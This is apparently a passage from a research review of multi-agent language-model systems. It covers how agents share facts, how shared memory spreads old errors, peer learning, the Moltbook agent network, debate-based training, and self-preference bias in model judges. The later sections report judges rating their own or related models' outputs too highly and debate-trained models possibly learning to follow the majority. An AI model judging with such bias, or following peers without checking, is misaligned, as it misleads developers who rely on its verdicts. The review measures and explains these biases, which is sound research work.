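HiddenBench suggests that agents use facts well once someone has mentioned them. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It split the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among groups of 2 to 100 agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 per cent. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek earned 88.0 per cent in partial credit but solved only 62.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues infer that agents gathered the information but failed to combine it.

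Partial credit is weak evidence for that inference, because it measures how good the answers were rather than what each agent had received. The two benchmarks also differ in how hard the task is once an agent has all the information. Combining four facts about a bridge and a tunnel is easy, but sorting numbers from 50 agents is laborious.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three points at which communication can fail: the message format may be unable to carry the necessary information, the sender may omit the relevant fact, or the receiver may misuse what it receives.

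Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered, with both types equally likely. Each agent can honestly report only a 50 per cent chance that they match. Exchanging these probabilities tells the agents nothing new, but if they exchange the connector types, they learn whether the two match, which is 1 bit of information. Chu and Shen define the information lost by reporting only probabilities as the mutual information between the outcome and the agents' evidence, given those probabilities. On 60 product orders, combining probabilities gave 44 right answers and forwarding the facts gave 60. The results were the same with Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Votes weighted by stated confidence could lose information in the same way.

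Chu and Shen tested whether senders choose the right fact by giving one agent a table and a second agent the number of the relevant entry, with messages limited to 64 tokens. Both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent first asked for its entry, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Gemma did no better with this procedure, because in 32 of 50 exchanges the second agent left the entry number out of its message.

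Receivers sometimes failed too. In a test with 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete compressed table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly. Both benchmarks' conclusions can therefore be right for their own tasks, and only a record of which facts reached the receiver can show whether facts were missing or the receiver failed to use them.

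### Information that no single agent holds

The emergency task also shows why adding up each agent's contribution can mislead. The river's height and the dam's release rule out the bridge only when combined. Partial information decomposition divides the information two sources give about an outcome into four parts: redundant information, which either source gives alone; unique information from the first source; unique information from the second; and synergistic information, which the sources give only together.

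James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, criticise transfer entropy for adding unique and synergistic information together. In a version of one of their examples adapted to agents, a critic tosses a coin to decide whether to tell an agent to keep or reverse its yes-or-no answer, and the agent obeys. The transfer entropy from the critic to the agent is 1 bit, but the critic's message alone doesn't help predict the next answer. Predicting it requires both the message and the agent's last answer, so James and colleagues object to treating the bit as information that flowed from the critic.

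There is no generally accepted definition of unique information, and different definitions divide the transfer entropy differently. In the earlier case of an agent that adopts its peer's answer in half of disagreements, the peer's answer and the agent's own last answer each provide 0.19 bits of information about the agent's next answer. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of these two figures, which makes all 0.31 bits of transfer entropy synergistic. Under a definition that gives independent sources no redundancy, 0.19 of those bits are unique to the peer and 0.12 are synergistic.

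In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied decomposition to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to "too high" in the same way, the total overshoots and swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently from one another.

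Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The control groups received only the rules. The second condition gave each agent a persona as well, and the third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. To check for coincidence, Riedl recalculated the measures after shuffling which agent made which guess. He also recalculated them after shifting each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks any alignment with the others.

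Pooled tests found synergy in all three conditions. The finding depends on pooling, because only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups showed significant synergy at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. Three agents' guesses together helped to predict the group's next error only in the third condition, where they added little to the prediction from the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

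Any influence between agents passed through the shared feedback, so these results cannot show that an agent learned from a particular peer. Decomposition would also be difficult to apply to ordinary debates, because the number of terms grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four, and small samples tend to inflate the estimates. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless argues that researchers should use decomposition before describing a group as more than the sum of its parts. It also mentions simpler summaries that give only the balance between synergy and redundancy.

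The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or mutual information | Outputs that vary together | Direction, and whether anything passed between agents | Both agents' outputs on many questions |
| Link between a message and its sender's actions | Informative messages | Whether anyone acts on them | Messages and the sender's later actions |
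| Transfer entropy | Messages that help to predict a peer's next answer | Hidden common causes, and influence already predictable from the agent's past | Answers in time order on many questions |
| Counterfactual influence | Answers that change when the message changes | Whether the change is an improvement | Reruns with several realistic replacement messages |
| Task with private facts | Whether the group used facts that no member had alone | Which step failed, unless researchers track each fact | Controlled facts and a comparison run with all of them |
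| Information decomposition | Whether sources overlap or matter only together | Causes, and a single agreed value | Many runs and very few sources |

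## Do agents improve by reading one another's past work?

Most of the experiments so far concern messages about a single task. Agents can also read stored records of earlier tasks. If several agents write to the same store, one agent's discovery could save the others from repeating the work. But the store can also fill up with an agent's own old work, and the agent may then mostly repeat itself after reading it.

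### How a shared memory works

A typical entry records the task, what the agent did and how well it turned out. Some systems store the complete log of actions, while others have the model condense it into a rule, a summary or a piece of reusable code.

When a new task arrives, a program searches the store for entries about similar tasks. It converts each task description into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the program ranks entries by how close their embeddings are to the new task's and copies the closest few into the prompt as examples.

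A close entry may still be a bad example. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Task Experiential Learning on LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, therefore rank entries by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × reward

where the reward measures how well the stored step worked. An entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a reward of 0.4 scores 0.65, so it loses to a less similar but more successful entry with 0.7 and 0.8, which scores 0.75.

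Even with this rule, past work helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When GPT-3.5 agents received a stored example at every step, their quality score on software projects rose from 67.2 to 76.4 per cent, but their accuracy on school maths fell from 70 to 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that software projects share parts, such as a module for managing users, while one maths solution helps little with the next problem. The maths scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably had only 30 questions.

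Each agent in that system reads only its own entries. Even when a store is open to everyone, agents may still retrieve mostly what they wrote themselves. If five agents contribute equally but one handles all the database questions, most of the entries closest to a new database question will be that agent's, although it wrote only a fifth of the store.

An agent's own entries also accumulate over time. In one experiment in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent started with 100 prepared examples and stored everything it did. By the end it had 2,411 entries, about 96 per cent of them its own.

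### Repeating retrieved work, errors included

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent started with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add to the set. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

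| What the agent added to its memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the difference was clear in two of the three tasks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to experience-following, their term for an agent's tendency to produce output closer to a stored output when the tasks are more similar. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so some of that resemblance would appear even if the agent ignored its memory.

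A better test kept the same retrieved entries in the driving task but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the stored outputs must have been lowering its success rate. For the agent that stored everything, the gap between using its own outputs and using correct ones widened as it completed more tasks, which would be expected if it copied old errors and then stored the copies. Errors build up similarly within one agent's conversation, where wrong totals lead to more wrong totals.

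For the best results in the table, the researchers used the right answers to simulate a careful human reviewer, a check that most agents don't have. A language model was a much less dependable checker. When the researchers also used it to delete entries that had led to poor results, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. With the right answers, the same deletion rule raised accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent.

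Deleting a bad entry may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent finds a mug in the fridge and stores the rule "look in the fridge first". In later tasks it opens the fridge first, and some of those tasks succeed for other reasons. Someone deletes the rule, but the logs still contain successful runs that begin at the fridge, and the agent extracts the rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). They propose that agents keep the logs but write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards.

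On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it stored the guidance for later use. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was already good at these tasks, succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7 per cent when it stored it. On a simulated shopping site, Llama scored 12.3 points higher and Qwen 6.7 points higher when they discarded the guidance than when they stored it.

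These gaps are good evidence against storing unchecked rules, but they don't establish that faulty rules led agents to write more faulty rules. A faulty rule does damage every time the agent reads it, even if it never leads to another. The evidence that one leads to another is a statistical association between flawed rules and the rules agents wrote later, which Wang and colleagues describe only as consistent with their explanation.

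Agents can benefit from their own past work. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, agents with no stored experience succeeded 40.6 per cent of the time. The success rate was 49.0 per cent for agents with stored rules, 53.5 per cent for those that could retrieve old logs, and 59.9 per cent for those that wrote temporary guidance from the logs. An agent that reads its peers' records may therefore improve only because it has more experience to draw on, so studies should compare it with an agent that has had as much practice alone.

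### Peers' histories or more practice

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, made that comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5. In the social condition, the five agents worked through several rounds of a task and could read everyone's history between rounds. In the solo condition, each agent saw only its own history but received as many attempts as the whole group had made, so the amount of experience was the same in both conditions.

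Reading peers' histories made no measurable difference on one task, open-ended machine-learning research. This is weak evidence about research in general because the budget allowed only one research problem. The two models that judged the results, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, were also versions of two of the competitors.

Another task was Drug Wars, a trading game that lasts 30 days. Players start with $5,000 in cash and $5,000 of debt, and their score is their cash minus their debt. Debt grows by 4 per cent a day and savings by only 3, so it makes sense to repay the debt early. All six locations have the same prices on the same day, so players profit from choosing when to trade, for example by selling during a boom that multiplies a price by 2.3. An agent could miss these patterns in its own games and find them in a peer's log.

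In this game, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with their peers' histories than after the same amount of practice alone, while Kimi-K2.5 did worse. The strongest agent did no better with peers than alone. Pan and colleagues conclude that peers mainly help agents that have stopped improving by themselves. Agents given their peers' histories also get far fewer attempts of their own, which may hurt an agent that is still improving.

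### A new player behind an old name

An agent that reads its opponents' past games could get better at the game in general or learn the habits of particular opponents. Pan and colleagues tested this with Splendor, a board game in which players collect gems to buy cards and race to 15 points. The same five models played 16 rounds of five games each, with a different model sitting out each game. They could read past games before a round but not during their turns.

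The researchers then had a different model play under an opponent's name. Suppose DeepSeek has learned from the records that the player called Doubao always saves up for expensive cards. If a different model now plays as Doubao, that knowledge should stop helping DeepSeek, whereas a general improvement should still help. The agents mostly kept their advantage, which suggests that they had improved in general. DeepSeek's play against Doubao was an exception and showed signs of a strategy specific to that opponent. Any single result needs caution, because the replacement may be a weaker or stronger player than the original.

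### How much of the history to show

In a further experiment with the trading game, Pan and colleagues varied what agents could read about earlier rounds.

| What agents could read | Average score of the five agents |
|---|---|
| No history | 28.2 |
| Everyone's full history | 38.6 |
| Rankings only | 43.4 |
| The best run only | 55.4 |
| A written summary | 33.0 |

Agents that read only the best run finished with about twice as much money as agents that read nothing. The scores are printed without a unit but are almost certainly in thousands of dollars, since a final balance of $28 would be less than the price of most goods in the game.

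Full histories also include the best run, so the extra material apparently made that run less useful. Long logs mix good trades with bad ones, and they may not have fitted in the prompt, because the program began trimming DeepSeek's input at 96,000 tokens. It is harder to explain why rankings alone did better than full histories. An agent can learn from a ranking that a higher score is possible, but not how to reach it. The 4.8-point difference might be due to chance.

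A few agents can also account for most of a difference between these averages. One agent earning an extra $52,000 could produce the whole 10.4-point gap between full history and none. Individual agents did depart from the average when given summaries. Pan and colleagues report that summaries often worked better than raw logs, but the average score with a summary was 5.6 points lower, so the agents that did worse with summaries must have lost more in total than the others gained.

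GPT-5.4 wrote all the summaries in this experiment, so the low average may reflect what it included in them. The success of the best run is not purely evidence of learning from peers either, because that run was one agent's own earlier work.

### Passing on written lessons

The agents in *Lessons Learned* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) write down for one another why a run succeeded, whereas the trading agents had to work this out for themselves. The *Lessons Learned* team is three small coding models, Deepseek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which try to make a program run faster.

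Each agent first rewrites the program alone. The system compiles the new version, tests whether it still gives the right results and times it. The agent receives the outcome and writes a short lesson explaining it. In one example, an agent reorders the loops in a program that multiplies matrices and writes that the new order makes better use of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. In the next round, all three agents read a selection of lessons from a shared bank, rewrite the program again and add new lessons.

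Half of the selected lessons are those with the highest speedups. The other half are the remaining lessons whose text is most similar to the program, which leaves room for warnings about failed attempts. A lesson's ranking also changes when agents use it. If a lesson came from a version that ran s times as fast as the original, the system ranks it by

s × c / n

where n is the number of agents that tried it. Each agent that beats the speedup s adds slightly more than 1 to c, and each agent that falls short adds slightly less. Suppose a lesson came with a speedup of 2, the adjustment is 0.1, and two of three agents beat that speedup. Then c is 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.9 = 3.1, and the lesson's ranking score rises to about 2.07. If all three had fallen short, it would have dropped to 1.8.

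On ParEval, a set of 60 scientific programming tasks, the team made ordinary single-threaded programs 2.16 times as fast on average. The speedup was 1.72 for GPT-4o, a much larger model, and 1.60 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B alone. The team's programs were correct 91 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o's. On tasks where the program could use several processor cores, the team's speedup was 3.46, well above GPT-4o's 2.93 but barely above the 3.43 of a rival system in which copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B plan, write and debug the code.

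The team's lead over GPT-4o does not show how much the lessons contributed, because the team had several attempts and returned its fastest solution. A single Qwen2.5-Coder-14B agent that repeatedly reflected on feedback about its own code is a closer comparison, and it reached a speedup of 1.88 on the single-threaded tasks. But that agent worked without two other models. The main comparison does not isolate the effect of peers' lessons, because it has no condition in which the same three models get the same number of attempts and each reads only its own lessons.

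*EVOCHAMBER* had Qwen3-8B agents learn from a stream of tasks. It removed parts of its system in turn and found that transfer between agents contributed most to the gains.

Coding lessons are also easier to judge than most debate messages because each lesson comes with the measured result of running the code. An agent in a debate usually has to judge a peer's claim by its wording. The explanation in a coding lesson can still be wrong, but the system will lower the lesson's ranking if the advice fails when other agents use it.

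### What agents do on their own social network

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026. Researchers can use it to study agents that read one another's work but have no shared task. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for socialization there, which they define as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction rather than by its own drift or outside events.

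Li, Li and Zhou found little sign that the agents influenced one another, a pattern they call "interaction without influence". The average topic of each day's posts soon settled, but individual posts remained as varied as before, so the agents were not converging on a common way of writing. Agents did not adapt to feedback or become more like the agents they interacted with. What they wrote about seemed to depend on their underlying model or their initial prompt.

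*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It reports that 91.4 per cent of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6 per cent of conversations no reply received a reply. Agents reciprocated 3.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human social networks. *Agents in the Wild* reports a similar figure, 4.1 per cent, over nine days.

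The way the site works explains much of this. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, for example by checking the feed and perhaps commenting. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist, and a redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. An agent stops when it finishes the checklist, so it has no reason to return to a thread unless that is one of the steps.

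A Moltbook agent may also not remember the thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of the agents. Owners can set up their agents differently, so each description may be true of some agents. But an agent with no record of an exchange cannot adapt to it, so Moltbook is better evidence of how people currently set up agents than of what language models can learn from peers.

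*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, did find signs of influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from the personas in their profiles. They also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. But an agent could post more often after a success, or use a community's usual format, without taking up any of its peers' ideas.

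Neither kind of result comes from an experiment. An agent might post more after a popular post because it was already in a busy period, and we can't observe the same month without the upvotes. Some posts also reflect what people wanted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the regularity of the 30-minute cycle to distinguish agents running on their own from agents that a person had prompted. The site's most famous episodes, such as agents founding religions, were overwhelmingly the work of people. An owner who sees a post become popular may ask for more like it, which would look in the record like an agent responding to its peers.

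### Training on debates

Training can make peers' influence permanent. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model debate maths problems over two rounds. They then trained the model to raise the probability of replies that reached the majority's final answer and lower that of replies that reached a different one. The training used neither an answer key nor a model judge, whose verdicts some other methods train on.

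The researchers tested whether the peers' text mattered by training one version of each model with the peers' replies in its prompt and another without them. Both versions then debated new grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents before and after they read one another's answers.

| Model | Trained without peers' replies | Trained with peers' replies |
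|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 65.9% → 67.9% | 66.7% → 70.6% |
| Phi, 4 billion parameters | 74.7% → 74.6% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 75.8% → 78.0% | 77.7% → 81.2% |

Models trained with peers' replies scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher even before the debate. They also gained more from it, improving by 1.2 to 3.9 points between the rounds, while the change for the other versions ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 2.2. This suggests that the training taught them something about using a peer's answer as well as about maths. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the larger Llama model reached a final accuracy of 57.8 per cent with peers' replies in its training and 51.5 per cent without them.

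The models may partly have learned to side with the majority. The training rewards any reply that ends on the majority's answer, so a model can get the reward by counting its peers' answers instead of checking them. When most agents are right, siding with the majority also raises average accuracy. But the group's majority vote on GSM8K improved too, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, which conformity alone would not easily produce. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method could still amplify biases the model already has. If all three copies share a misconception, the training makes the next version more likely to give the same wrong answer.

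## Do model judges favour their own outputs?

When a group of agents produces competing answers, developers often use a language model to judge them. The model judge receives the question, one or more answers and an instruction to assess them. It may pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison), score each answer, or check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, choose a group's final answer and select text for training.

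A model judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers as well as their quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). In 55.4 per cent of comparisons, the judge named a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Researchers can reduce this problem by running every comparison in both orders. Self-preference, in which a judge rates its own output above another model's output of equal quality, is harder to measure and remove. An agent with this bias would tend to learn too little from its peers.

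### Recognition and predictability

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers trained models on a small number of examples to tell their own summaries from other texts. They varied this training to produce models that were better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and self-preference rose linearly with this ability.

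Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered another explanation in the same year, based on how predictable a text is to the judge. They found that GPT-4 favoured its own outputs and that model judges rated predictable text more highly than people did, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues recount in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it.

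The two explanations differ in which text a judge should favour. A judge that relies on recognition should favour only text that it identifies as its own, while one that favours predictable text should also favour models that write in a similar way, even if it can't identify the author.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A strong model will often prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Comparing how often a judge picks its own answer with how often that answer is better can mask some of its errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a judge's answer is better than a rival's on 80 of 100 questions, and the judge picks its own 85 times. The difference is only 5, but the judge may have wrongly picked its own answer 9 times and wrongly picked the rival's 4 times.

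Several studies therefore look only at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse, where any vote for itself is a mistake. In this example there are 20 such questions, and the judge votes for itself on 9 of them, or 45 per cent. A judge that tossed a coin would do so 50 per cent of the time, so this rate alone is not evidence of bias. These are also questions that the judge failed to answer well, so it may be poor at judging anyone's answers to them.

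### Replacing the judge's answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from poor judgement with a substitution test.

1. They find questions on which the judge's answer was inferior to a reference answer.
2. They measure the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over the reference.
3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also inferior to the reference, and measure the probability again. If there are several such answers, they average the results.
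4. They subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because in step 3 none of the answers is the judge's own.

They applied the test to 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, using data and methods from four earlier studies. On average, about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

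The table gives some of the individual results. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests, and XSum consists of news articles to summarise. The third column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for a substitute | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
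| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B's bias on AlpacaEval nearly disappears, but more than half of Gemma's remains. The average reduction is still 90 per cent because some judges preferred the substitute, so their apparent bias fell by more than 100 per cent. On XSum, one of the datasets where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference, GPT-4 judged other models' inferior summaries much more leniently than its own inferior ones.

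Larger models tended to retain more bias. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 19.3 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. However, the larger models made fewer mistakes, so the 19.3-point figure is based on only 50 questions.

A substitute may also differ in quality from the answer it replaces. Both lost to the reference, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. On AlpacaEval, three other language models decided which answers had lost. Some of Gemma's 22.9 points could therefore be due to its losing answers being better than the substitutes. Across judges, at least, the substitutes came from models with similar overall success rates.

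In multiple-choice tests, a judge that wrongly answers B will vote for any reply that gives B, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

### Taking writing style out of the comparison

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 sentences it found most useful, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

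The models still had distinct preferences. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection with 50.7 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent by chance. But no model had written any of the sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own phrasing.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so those selections may simply have been good. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness. They also left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Average self-preference among the other eight judges was then 0.003 points.

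With all ten judges included, the same calculation gave 0.18 points, so the exclusion changes the result. A second analysis included all ten and let the size of the bias vary between judges. It found no significant self-preference on average but large differences between judges, so individual judges may still have been biased.

Chae and colleagues then added labels. They paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had rated about equally. They showed each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the quality being rated. The selection's actual source had no detectable effect.

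All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another's. Compared with their ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for "own" selections by 0.28 points and left the others almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 left its scores for "own" selections unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34. Six judges both raised their "own" scores and lowered the others. Labels also change how agents treat text in debates, but the direction of that effect is disputed.

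The effect was less uniform when the judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A judge may associate its own work with certain strengths and weaknesses, not just with higher quality.

### Why other blind tests still find a preference

Ansari and colleagues found strong self-preference in ordinary text, even when the models weren't told who had written it. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. To account for differences in quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all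 eight favoured themselves.

This method controls for an answer's quality but not for the judge's standard of quality. If a model's standard for a good medical answer is that it covers every rare complication, the model will write such answers and also rank them highly. It may also repeat a medical error as a judge that it made as an author. Both effects would distort a ranking even if the judge did not recognise its own work.

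On average, Chae's models did not favour selections that fitted their own tastes. Full answers carry a style that selections from a fixed pool of sentences lack, which may explain the difference. The judging procedure may also matter, since Chae's judges saw one selection at a time, while Ansari's ranked eight answers side by side. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found significantly more self-preference when open models compared two answers directly than when they assessed each answer separately.

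In Ansari's test, revealing the names of the models that wrote the outputs slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 positions. This need not contradict Chae's finding about labels, because a judge may not recognise "gpt-5.6-sol" as its own name, whereas the words "your own" explicitly identify the output as the judge's.

The direction of the bias varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter-point of each other on a ten-point scale. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer, whichever came first, in 74.1 per cent of comparisons. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer 43.4 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose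 its own answer in only 19.3 per cent of comparisons, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent.

The baseline averages over many other models' answers, so it can't fully remove a general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues regard it as doing so. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges favour, its votes for that style will still look like self-preference. Comparing its votes with other judges' votes on the same pairs, as Ansari and colleagues did with rankings, would help to separate self-preference from a shared preference for the style.

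### Checklists and shared mistakes

Rubrics might seem to leave less room for bias, because the judge decides only whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. The measure of bias is a ratio:

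ratio = P(wrongly passes its own failure) / P(wrongly passes an unrelated model's failure)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a hidden test that the code had to pass, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

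GPT-5's ratio of 20 looks worse than it is, because the model judged 97 per cent of all the tests correctly. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. Its mistakes also came on harder problems, where any judge would struggle. When Pombal and colleagues compared only problems of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15, and to zero on the easiest problems.

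Part of what remains may come from the judge repeating its own mistakes. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the code. It would then pass the bug whether the code was its own or another model's, so it would not be favouring itself. Comparing models on equally difficult problems doesn't rule this out. A developer who relies on the judge gets the same wrong verdict whether the cause is a repeated mistake or self-preference, but hiding the author's style would not fix a repeated mistake.

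The effects were smaller but still important on HealthBench, whose rubrics for medical chats include matters of opinion. Measured against the majority verdict of five judges, GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it rated models in general. The figure was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B, while Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy.

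### Favouring relatives

If judges like text that resembles their own, they should also favour related models. Awuni and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge, since a Qwen judge might vote for Qwen models more often simply because they are better. Qwen answers won 62.0 per cent of the support from Qwen judges and 54.4 per cent from other families' judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi answers were weaker, with 49.7 per cent from Yi judges and 42.1 per cent from the others, but the difference was the same.

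The obvious method would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. With the better method, all four model families favoured their own outputs, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons didn't shrink the effect.

Predictability seems to explain much of this preference. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61 per cent. This is a correlation, however, and related models may share other habits that accompany predictable wording. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, so it remains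 unclear whether predictability causes the preference.

A similar pattern appears when models judge descriptions of pictures. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions. All 12 favoured their own. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, which share some of its components and training data.

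Models can also become related through training, because developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. Their score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under that teacher and another. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60 per cent win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is higher than the average by a fifth.

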